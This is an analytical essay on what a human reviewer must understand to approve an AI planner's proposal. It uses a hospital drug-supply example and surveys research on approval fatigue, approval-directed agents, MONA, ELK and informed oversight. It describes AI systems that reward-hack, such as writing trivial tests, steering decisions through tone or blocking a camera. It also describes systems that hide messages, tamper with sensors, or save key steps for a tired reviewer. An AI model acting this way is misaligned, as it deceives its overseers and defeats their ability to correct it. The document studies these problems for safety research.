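The plan's model of the world may also be wrong. Mathematicians can choose their axioms, but a planner's assumptions, such as that a supplier will deliver every week, may be false. Even a computer-checked proof that the plan reaches its goal would show only that the plan succeeds if the model is accurate. The proof checker would not detect that the delivery records contain no shutdowns. A plan can also do damage on the way to its goal, whereas an odd step in a proof does no harm.

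### People who approve one action at a time

Many AI agents already ask the user for permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. The weakness of this arrangement is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Some users admit to approving requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so users are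 probably less careful than they reported.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study that suggests people are much worse than an automatic classifier at stopping dangerous commands. The 1,053 paid testers didn't know the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. People stopped six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

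Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people at work may be more alert. Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. That proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because plans more often differ from what they want.

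Practice may not make a reviewer better at judging steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research on automation that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight requires. The reviewer would then be least able to judge a step when correction is most needed.

People who think understanding each step is enough can reply that a reviewer who approves a step without reading it doesn't understand it. But sometimes the prompt doesn't give the reviewer enough information to understand the step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever the script contains, which the command doesn't show.

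Reviewers can still approve actions that go beyond the task when those actions are described clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language, stating the recipient, the amount of money or the data involved. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task, or 40.3%. They spent about eight seconds on each action on average.

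Some of those approvals were hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the figure is still 32%. Twelve people let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages. They almost certainly understood what these actions were.

Yan also had 35 participants set rules in advance for whether the agent could spend money, send or publish things, delete things, and read private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them. This casts doubt on the idea that people will set the right limits beforehand, since they mostly postponed the decision even with only four categories.

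Hossain and colleagues tested more directly how much knowing the step helps. They assigned 20 unpaid volunteers to each of four versions of an approval screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
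| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the exact details of the action still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. They approved fewer when the screen showed what the user had asked for and what the agent had already done. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points in favour of showing the combined effect, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points in favour to 3.8 against. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people using either of these two screens approved 7 out of 30 unsafe requests.

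A complete list of steps can even give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that displayed its plan and every action. In one task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, the participant believed a log entry that said the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two. In a second study, also with 12 people, those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The samples are small, but a reviewer of the hospital plan could easily make the same mistake, since each of its steps is reasonable.

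### How the view fares against the three planners

A reviewer who checks the mistaken planner's steps will find nothing wrong, because the missing fact isn't in any of them. Being able to stop partway is unlikely to help either. If the hospitals take six months to move their orders, the chance that the supplier shuts down in that time is about 1.5%, so the trial will almost certainly look like a success.

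The mis-scored planner's steps look just as good. Process supervision might keep developers from building such a planner. However, if developers reward a planner for proposing steps that reviewers approve, it can learn which steps look harmless to someone who reads for eight seconds.

Checking steps works against a clumsy deceptive planner. The reviewer can see a payment to an unknown account, or a clause that forbids the hospitals to buy elsewhere. A more careful planner would use only individually innocent steps, keep its reasons for them to itself, and leave the most important step until the reviewer was tired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind already anticipates attacks that deliberately cause approval fatigue.

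An invariant enforced by software is the only form of step checking that works against all three. If the ordering system refused any step that broke R ≥ 40d, and its stock figures were accurate, no planner, whatever its reasons, could leave the hospitals with a reserve too small for a 40-day shutdown. The hospitals would have to supply the 40-day figure themselves, because the proposal contains no mention of a shutdown.

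## The view that the reviewer must foresee the consequences

A limit on the hospitals' reserve protects patients only if someone first thinks of a long shutdown. On the view that reviewers must foresee the consequences, their whole job is to think of such things. Running out of the drug does patients the same harm no matter who chose the supplier or why. A reviewer who knows that the plan carries a 3% chance each year of four weeks without the drug can refuse it without reading the contract.

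This kind of review can also be shorter, because a plan may have thousands of steps but only a few results that anyone cares about. Drug regulators already work somewhat like this. They approve medicines on evidence of what happens to patients, sometimes when nobody knows exactly how the medicine works. A forecast can also cover events that aren't steps in the plan, such as a shutdown.

Even a deceptive planner should fail against a reviewer who can accurately forecast a plan's consequences. If the planner's secret purpose would make the hospitals worse off, the forecast will include the damage, and if it wouldn't, the hospitals have less reason to care. But accurate forecasts are hard to get. Some researchers would rely on the reviewer's own judgement of what an action will lead to, and others on an explicit model of the world that people have checked.

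### What "15 stockouts" leaves out

The proposal's forecast of 15 stockouts a year leaves out the consequences of shutdowns, which would add an average of about five hospital-days without the drug each year. If an ordinary stockout lasts one day, the 15 in the forecast add up to 15 hospital-days, and shutdowns increase the total by a third. But no actual year will match the average for shutdowns. In about 97 years out of 100, they add nothing, and in the other three they add 168 hospital-days. Patients who can wait a day for the drug may not be able to wait four weeks. The reviewer therefore needs the range of outcomes and their chances, because adding the average to the forecast would still hide the rare four-week shortage.

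The 3% estimate also needs a basis. Suppose the delivery records cover ten years with this supplier and show no shutdown. If the true risk is 3% a year, the chance of ten clean years is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the hospitals should expect a clean record even though the danger is real. By the usual 95% standard, ten clean years can't rule out a risk as high as about 26% a year. The mistaken planner treats the same record as evidence of no risk. A pharmacist who remembers a factory fire at another company might forecast better from much less data.

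### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building the overseer's judgement into how an agent chooses its actions. His Arbital essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In a later Arbital essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes V(a) for the extent to which the human would consider action *a* to be good upon reflection, and Arthur picks the action that maximises V(a).

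If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. A goal-directed agent would instead look for the action with the best results, including results that Hugh couldn't anticipate. Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions, because an action has to look good to both.

Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit. Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings and rarely needs a real one, so the imagined Hugh can spend hours on each decision, with help from computers and assistants. Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, and a program that makes billions of such choices could play far better than he does. Christiano acknowledges that a system built from approved parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He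 calls this a feature, but under a legibility rule it would be a defect, because Hugh could foresee what each small choice does without knowing what the whole system will do.

Christiano also argues that approval-direction fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes a careless agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem. This is a real advantage against malice, but it wouldn't help the hospitals much, because a careless plan can leave them without the drug for just as long as a malicious one.

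Hugh also has to rate risks properly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano would have Hugh approve of crossing only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or penalise a collapse far more heavily than needless caution. If a collapse scored −1,000, a safe crossing 1 and a detour 0.9, crossing would have an expected rating of about −9 and Arthur would take the detour. The hospital reviewer could easily make the mistake of rewarding whichever plan turns out best, because in 97 years out of 100 the plan with the thin reserve will turn out cheaper and do no harm.

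### Training on the overseer's foresight

In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it. The method addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward for behaviour its designers would not want. It deals only with multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary.

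In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Training judges the action aᵢ, taken in situation sᵢ, by its own reward plus the rewards that follow:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

The factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because later rewards count towards earlier actions, training can discover strategies that pay off many steps later, whether or not anyone understands them. MONA drops those later terms and judges each action only by

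rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this estimate on what the action led to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer can see are useful.

A planner might first design the hospitals' system for reporting stockouts, then propose purchasing plans and be rewarded when few stockouts are reported. A reporting system that misses half the stockouts raises every later reward, so ordinary training will strengthen the choice of that system even if nobody notices the flaw. Under MONA, the later rewards don't affect the earlier choice. The planner's reward for the reporting system depends only on how valuable the overseer thinks it is, and an overseer who sees no point in an odd feature gives no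 reward for it, even without recognising it as a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent still has a reason to make the overseer overrate its current action.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial tasks. In the two that used language models, they gave both methods the same feedback. In one of these, a version of Google's Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times,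 with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on separate tests that neither agent had written.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and was hardly ever penalised, because it had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and then to decide by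 the tone.

The third task took place on a small grid, where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent could get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did what its designers intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did what they intended 99.9% of the time.

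That MONA agent's overseer had perfect foresight, which the experimenters had calculated from a policy that did the task properly. Heath replaced it with an overseer that had learned from examples. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have had too little training. An agent that can hardly do the task also has little chance to cheat at it. We can therefore learn little from this result about how safe MONA is with an imperfect overseer.

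Another loan experiment shows more clearly what the overseer should forecast. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with the result of giving that summary to a fixed copy of the model and letting the copy decide. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. A more accurate forecast can therefore be a worse safeguard if it predicts the score instead of the things people care about.

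### What the overseer's foresight costs

The designers of the loan task wanted the agent to give up the reward it could gain from nationality. In other tasks, agents trained with MONA would also miss good strategies that no overseer would have expected. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have found it.

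The loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if approval is ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if approval measures how well the expert would do from that point on. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. But in *MONA*, a blog post about the same research, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that for sufficiently superhuman systems it is worth giving up excellent plans that are incomprehensible.

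MONA also doesn't prevent training from rewarding a single step that looks better than it is. This matters a great deal for reviewing plans, because writing a whole proposal in one go counts as only one step. If the overseers who rated such proposals during training never thought of shutdowns, MONA would reward the hospital plan just as ordinary training would. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, but that still depends on how far ahead the overseer can see.

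Small steps help most when mistakes show up quickly. A commenter on the blog post asked whether agents would learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. The reply gave the example of booking a restaurant table, where an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu page but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. A hospital that cuts its reserve too far may get no such correction for decades.

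### A forecast from a checked model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would rely much less on anyone's unaided foresight. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI system's output;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

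The hospitals might specify that each year there must be at least a 99% chance that no hospital goes more than seven days without the drug. If the world model includes the 3% risk of a 40-day shutdown, the verifier will reject the single-supplier plan, because it leaves a 3% chance of 28 days without supply. Neither the planner's motives nor its forecast of 15 stockouts affects this result. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the system that made the plan.

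Suppose the planner then raises the reserve to 33 days. A 40-day shutdown would now leave the hospitals without the drug for exactly seven days, so the plan passes. But if a real shutdown lasts 50 days, they will go without it for 17. The proof is correct, but it is about a model in which shutdowns last 40 days. A reviewer who approves the plan because of the proof has to know that the 40-day figure is in the model and that the plan leaves no margin for a longer shutdown.

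The reviewer therefore checks the model and the specification instead of the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A simulator that nobody can read ranks near the bottom, and models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank much higher. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a machine will have to learn the model for something as complex as an economy. They also accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and highly accurate.

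They suggest keeping such a model readable by specifying a range of things people might do and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. The hospitals' model could assume that the supplier might stop deliveries for any period up to 60 days, without explaining why. A pharmacist could understand that assumption in a minute and argue with it. With one supplier and the seven-day limit, the hospitals would then need 53 days' stock, which is the drawback of replacing a detailed forecast with a cautious one.

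Dalrymple asked for more human understanding in an earlier draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote under his online name, davidad, and now calls largely outdated. He hoped for a world model "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the sense that people understand existing science, so no single reviewer would have to grasp all of it. He considered the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and replied that Google has several billion lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. He also hoped that well-chosen concepts would keep specifications short. The comparison with code is encouraging, but engineers can also run their code and see it fail, while the hospitals can't stage a real shutdown to test their model.

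The mathematics may be a harder obstacle. The draft's method keeps many world models at once and checks the plan against the worst of them, using a theory of uncertainty called infra-Bayesianism. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, cites a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, that only three people fully understood the series of articles setting it out. A specialist in drug supply could check every number about suppliers and still not know what the method does with them.

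### Consequences that nobody listed

The main objection to this view is that nobody can list all the consequences of a plan. The reviewer's forecast will leave some out, and so will a world model's. If the forecast comes from the planner, the reviewer also has to trust the planner to be candid.

One reply is that a cautious limit can prevent harms that nobody has listed. Kolly and Segerie cite Dalrymple's example that people can protect their hearing by keeping music below 80 decibels, without understanding the music. Likewise, a 60-day reserve protects the hospitals for 60 days after deliveries stop, whether the cause is a fire, a strike or a bankruptcy. It doesn't protect them from a contaminated batch, which a single supplier could send to all six hospitals. So someone still has to think of each kind of harm, but not everything that could cause it.

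Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% a week, that bound is about 95% over a year and 77% over five years. But people have to estimate ε, and their estimate can't account for dangers they haven't thought of. Kolly and Segerie concede that the worst-case method helps with known dangers whose probability is hard to judge but doesn't solve the problem of unknown ones.

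Dalrymple and colleagues add that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic to model. But it doesn't show that people could understand such a model, and a planner that has the only accurate model can choose what to tell them.

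Reviewers can depend less on the planner's candour by getting a forecast from someone else. The hospitals could ask an insurer what it would charge to cover a long interruption, or have a second AI system make its own prediction. An independent forecast is less useful if it draws on the same delivery records, since it may contain the same gap. It can also miss something that only the planner knows. Suppose the planner has found evidence that the supplier is close to bankruptcy and that the real risk of a shutdown is 20% a year. The reviewer, working from the 3% figure, expects to lose about five hospital-days a year, when the true figure is about 34. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake, because the reviewer has correctly worked out the consequences of everything they know.

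## The view that the reviewer must know the planner's reasons

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house lead a murderous government. Anscombe argues that moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household are four descriptions of one action, and that asking "Why?" separates them. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household.

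Anscombe also imagines that the man knows about the poison but is only doing his usual job for his usual pay. On her account, he then fills the cistern intentionally but doesn't intentionally poison anyone. If he knew nothing about the poison and someone asked why he was poisoning the household, he could only reply that he didn't know he was. His movements and the resulting deaths are the same in every case.

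The man who doesn't know about the poison is like the mistaken planner, the man who cares only about his pay is like the mis-scored planner, and the poisoner is like the deceptive one. You can't tell which of them is at the pump by watching his arm or testing the water, but they would respond differently to a change. If someone told them about the poison, only the man who hadn't known would stop, and if someone cleaned the source, only the poisoner would stop or look for more poison.

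Asking a planner "Why?" helps the reviewer only if the answer is true. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a good reason for an action but do it for a different reason. He argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. If the same holds for planners, a reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the facts and seeing whether the choice changes. If the hospital planner says it chose the single supplier for its low cost, but would choose the same supplier at double the price, cost probably wasn't the reason.

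This view holds that nobody should approve the hospital plan without finding out why the planner chose it. The planner picked it from a great many plans, using information that the reviewer doesn't have. Two plans can look equally good to the reviewer even when the planner has good grounds for thinking one of them is much worse.

### An overseer who knows less than the agent

Christiano calls the kind of oversight that would solve this problem "informed oversight." One of his examples is an AI agent that defends a computer system. The user gives it a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack, so the agent searches for actions that will lead the user to conclude that there was none. It could stop the attackers or disable whatever would have revealed them, and the user would give it the same reward either way.

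Watching the agent more closely may not help. The user could see every bit that the agent sends across the network and still not know what those bits will do when they arrive. Christiano argues that a gap in the user's understanding can hide an attack as effectively as a gap in what they can see. Similarly, if the planner has evidence that the supplier is close to bankruptcy, the hospital reviewer could see every step of the plan without knowing about that evidence.

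Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An agent A produces an action y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). The overseer cares about U(y), which measures how good the action is. If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as the agent itself could make, an agent that tries to maximise its reward will also try to do what the overseer wants. But if the agent knows something about y that the overseer doesn't, it may find an action for which B(y) is high even though it expects U(y) to be low.

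This can happen even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. In one of Arbital's examples, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. The agent knows whether it has hidden a message in a picture, but the overseer can't tell, and so has to score both kinds of picture the same. In another, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits only part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solution probably won't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to any solution.

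A commenter on the page pointed out that the agent can easily justify its partial Sudoku by revealing the rest, but has no comparable way to show that a picture contains no message, although it could easily show that one does. The bankruptcy is more like the hidden message, because one document might prove that the supplier is in trouble, but no document could prove that nothing is wrong with it. The rationale a planner offers mostly contains arguments for the plan, so the reviewer also needs a way to get the planner's arguments against it.

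### Rewarding the planner for being open

Christiano suggested training the agent to explain its actions by adding a reward for informative explanations. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation makes the action look worse. Suppose the hospital plan earns 10 points if its weakness stays hidden and 2 if the overseer learns of it, and that a full explanation adds another 5. The planner gets 10 points for keeping quiet and 7 for explaining, so it keeps quiet.

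Saunders proposes that the overseer rate the action before reading the explanation, and then reward only new information. The planner would get 15 points for proposing the flawed plan and exposing the flaw. If it proposed the same plan again, the overseer would already know about the flaw, so the plan would earn 2 points and the explanation nothing. Explaining a flaw never lowers the planner's score, and the planner soon gains nothing by proposing that kind of plan.

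This works only if the explanation is general enough for the overseer to recognise similar plans. Saunders acknowledges that an agent may learn a trick before it can explain it, and that the scheme can't help with tricks that have no general explanation. The scheme also gives the highest scores to plans with flaws that nobody has seen before. That is acceptable in training, where people can rate a plan without carrying it out, but the hospitals couldn't use the same scores to decide which plan to approve.

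Saunders also considered doing without full knowledge. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, the overseer has only a small chance of detecting a forbidden action but imposes a very large penalty when it does. If a forbidden plan earns g points when it escapes notice, and the overseer detects it with probability p and takes away L points, the plan is worth

(1 − p)g − pL

on average. This is negative if L is greater than g(1 − p)/p. For a plan that earns 10 points and has a 1% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 990 points.

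If an honest plan also earns 10 points but has a 0.5% chance of setting off a false alarm, a penalty of that size will take away about half its average value. The planner might then avoid good plans that look suspicious. And since a penalty deters only a planner that knows it is doing something forbidden, the mistaken planner would still propose the single supplier.

### Knowing everything the planner knows

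Christiano's later criterion is that the overseer should be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. An overseer who met this criterion would know about any harm the agent could knowingly cause. The agent could still cause harm that neither of them foresaw.

Knowing what a planner knows is different from knowing its reasons. The mis-scored planner may know that suppliers shut down, but even a complete and honest list of its reasons wouldn't include shutdowns, because its score doesn't account for them.

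| Planner | A complete and honest list of its reasons | Everything it knows about how good the plan is |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Low cost and few stockouts | Nothing about shutdowns |
| Mis-scored | Low cost and few stockouts | Includes the risk of a shutdown |
| Deceptive | Its own purpose | Includes the risk of a shutdown and any harm its purpose would do to the hospitals |

The mistaken and mis-scored planners have the same reasons, so a reviewer who knew only those reasons couldn't tell whether better data would improve the plan. A list of reasons can still show a reviewer what was left out. A pharmacist who reads "low cost and few stockouts" and knows the list is complete can see that nobody has considered how long a stockout might last.

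Meeting Christiano's criterion would be very hard for one person. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks whether large enough teams of people could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though humans fundamentally can't understand it. He wants a question-answering system to have ascription universality, which roughly means being better informed than any particular simpler computation. The system could be a team of people with AI assistants who divide a hard question into easier ones.

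Other researchers asked what this would mean for a machine that proved theorems as Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician who found many results by intuition, often without giving proofs. Suppose an overseer checks a hundred of such a machine's claims and all of them are true. The machine may state only truths (H₁), or it may state truths only where someone can check (H₂). Both hypotheses predict the same perfect record, so the record doesn't change their relative odds:

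P(H₁ | record) / P(H₂ | record) = P(H₁) / P(H₂)

Christiano thinks it can still be reasonable to trust the machine if H₁ was much more plausible to begin with. He sees a problem if the machine is an agent that tells the truth to earn trust and then exploit it. The overseer would have to know about that plan, but the machine's answers would not reveal it. The hospitals might face a milder version of this problem if a planner had given them ten years of good advice on small purchases before proposing its first large contract.

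The criterion may be less strict than it seems. Christiano wrote that the overseer needs to know which facts the machine knows, but not everything about how it works. He was replying to a reader who thought the overseer might have to reverse-engineer the whole machine, which would make the method far too slow to compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano's example was linear regression, which fits a line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though the user would have found it much harder to choose the line by hand.

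### Asking a machine what it knows

A planner that knows about a danger could save the reviewer a lot of work by answering questions about it honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how to train a machine to do this. It imagines a vault that protects a diamond, with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI system considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video they are likely to prefer.

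Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. More cameras might help, but a capable enough system could fool those too. Christiano and his co-authors argue that the part of the system that predicts the video must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. They want to train another part, the reporter, to use that knowledge to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

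The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, but this may not keep it honest in harder cases, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about what happened into terms that people understand. The human simulator instead answers with whatever a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Their answers differ only when people would be wrong about what happened, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator does better, because it copies the mistakes.

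Even an honest reporter has to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC, the research centre that published the report, describes learning to do this as the core difficulty. For instance, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think in terms like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". Similarly, a hospital planner might track thousands of details about late payments and delayed shipments but have nothing that matches the reviewer's idea of a company close to bankruptcy.

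Christiano and colleagues discuss several ways to improve the training data or favour honest reporters, and argue that none solves the problem. But they wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could construct one plausible failure. They also noted that researchers had not thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches, so a method that fails the worst-case standard might still help the hospitals.

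"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is concerned with questions about the world and explicitly leaves out what the AI is "trying" to do. In its example, the vault's owner needs to know whether the diamond is there, not why the system tampered with the camera. The hospital reviewer could similarly ask, "Is this supplier likely to stop deliveries?" If the answer is honest, the reviewer can reject the plan without learning anything about the planner's motives. Eliciting latent knowledge is therefore at least as useful to someone who thinks the reviewer must foresee the plan's consequences as to someone who thinks the reviewer must know the planner's reasons. However, the reviewer has to think of the question, and knowing the planner's reasons would help.

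A later approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, comes closer to checking reasons. It tries to detect when a system's output has a different cause from usual, without necessarily understanding either cause. The vault's camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there, so an anomaly detector should raise an alarm if the picture has another cause. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, discussed the approach on the podcast AXRP (2023). He starts with a set of situations in which people believe the system does no serious harm, and asks how far that should reassure them about its behaviour elsewhere. If the system later does something bad, the standard response is to take it offline and retrain it.

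This kind of alarm could protect the hospitals if a planner that had always chosen suppliers on price and reliability suddenly chose one for another reason. It wouldn't help with the mis-scored planner, because that planner's fault is part of how it always chooses.

### "Only accept actions that we understand"

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, asked Christiano in an online exchange why an overseer shouldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale they can't understand. Such a legibility rule would limit the agent to what the overseer could follow, but Dai thought that was acceptable under iterated amplification, Christiano's training scheme in which each new AI system helps people oversee the next. The agent could also explain each action, as a hint to the overseer.

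Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that the rule would exclude all of them. More capable overseers might eventually understand those actions, but by then there would be more sophisticated actions they couldn't understand.

This is a strong argument about competition. Christiano and his co-authors have the same worry about the vault. Even if careful people refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans, someone else may build them because they work so well. But the argument doesn't show that the rule is unsafe for those who follow it. Hospitals that reject a plan they can't understand lose the savings, but their patients are no worse off than before. The Google DeepMind researchers who developed MONA would accept a similar loss for sufficiently superhuman systems.

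Christiano's answer about hints is more damaging. The overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, but an agent that wants approval has little reason to give one. The agent may also know things because of complicated patterns in its training data, and a hint may not be enough to convey them. In the hospital case, Dai's rule would give the plan a high rating, because it would mark the plan down only if the rationale were unclear, and the rationale is completely clear.

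Dai then explained that he had meant "understand" less strictly: the overseer must be able to see that an action is good, even if they can't say why. The agent could explain an action just by pointing to evidence that such actions work. Christiano replied that an overseer who accepts this faces the original problem again, because the agent may know why an action that seemed to work was bad. He is right about the security agent, whose actions would seem to work because it had disabled the alarms.

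Christiano also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" had a clear meaning. Any action has some consequences that people understand and others that they don't, and nobody can rule out further consequences that they have missed, so actions can't be sorted into those people understand and those they don't. Someone who wants to keep a legibility rule can make it more specific, for example by requiring the reviewer to know how long the hospitals could be without the drug. But a specific rule covers only the consequences that somebody thought to include. A reviewer can follow the rule "reject what you don't understand" only when they notice that they don't understand something.

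Dai next suggested that overseers ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. They would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences they hadn't foreseen, but the same happens when people make their own decisions. Christiano disagreed. He argued that people who arrive at a sophisticated decision themselves generally understand why it works, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search. He considers powerful searches dangerous for the same reason.

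A pharmacist who designs a purchasing plan may forget about shutdowns, but nothing makes her especially likely to forget the dangers of the worst plans. A planner that searches for plans reviewers will approve, however, can find the ones whose dangers the reviewers overlook.

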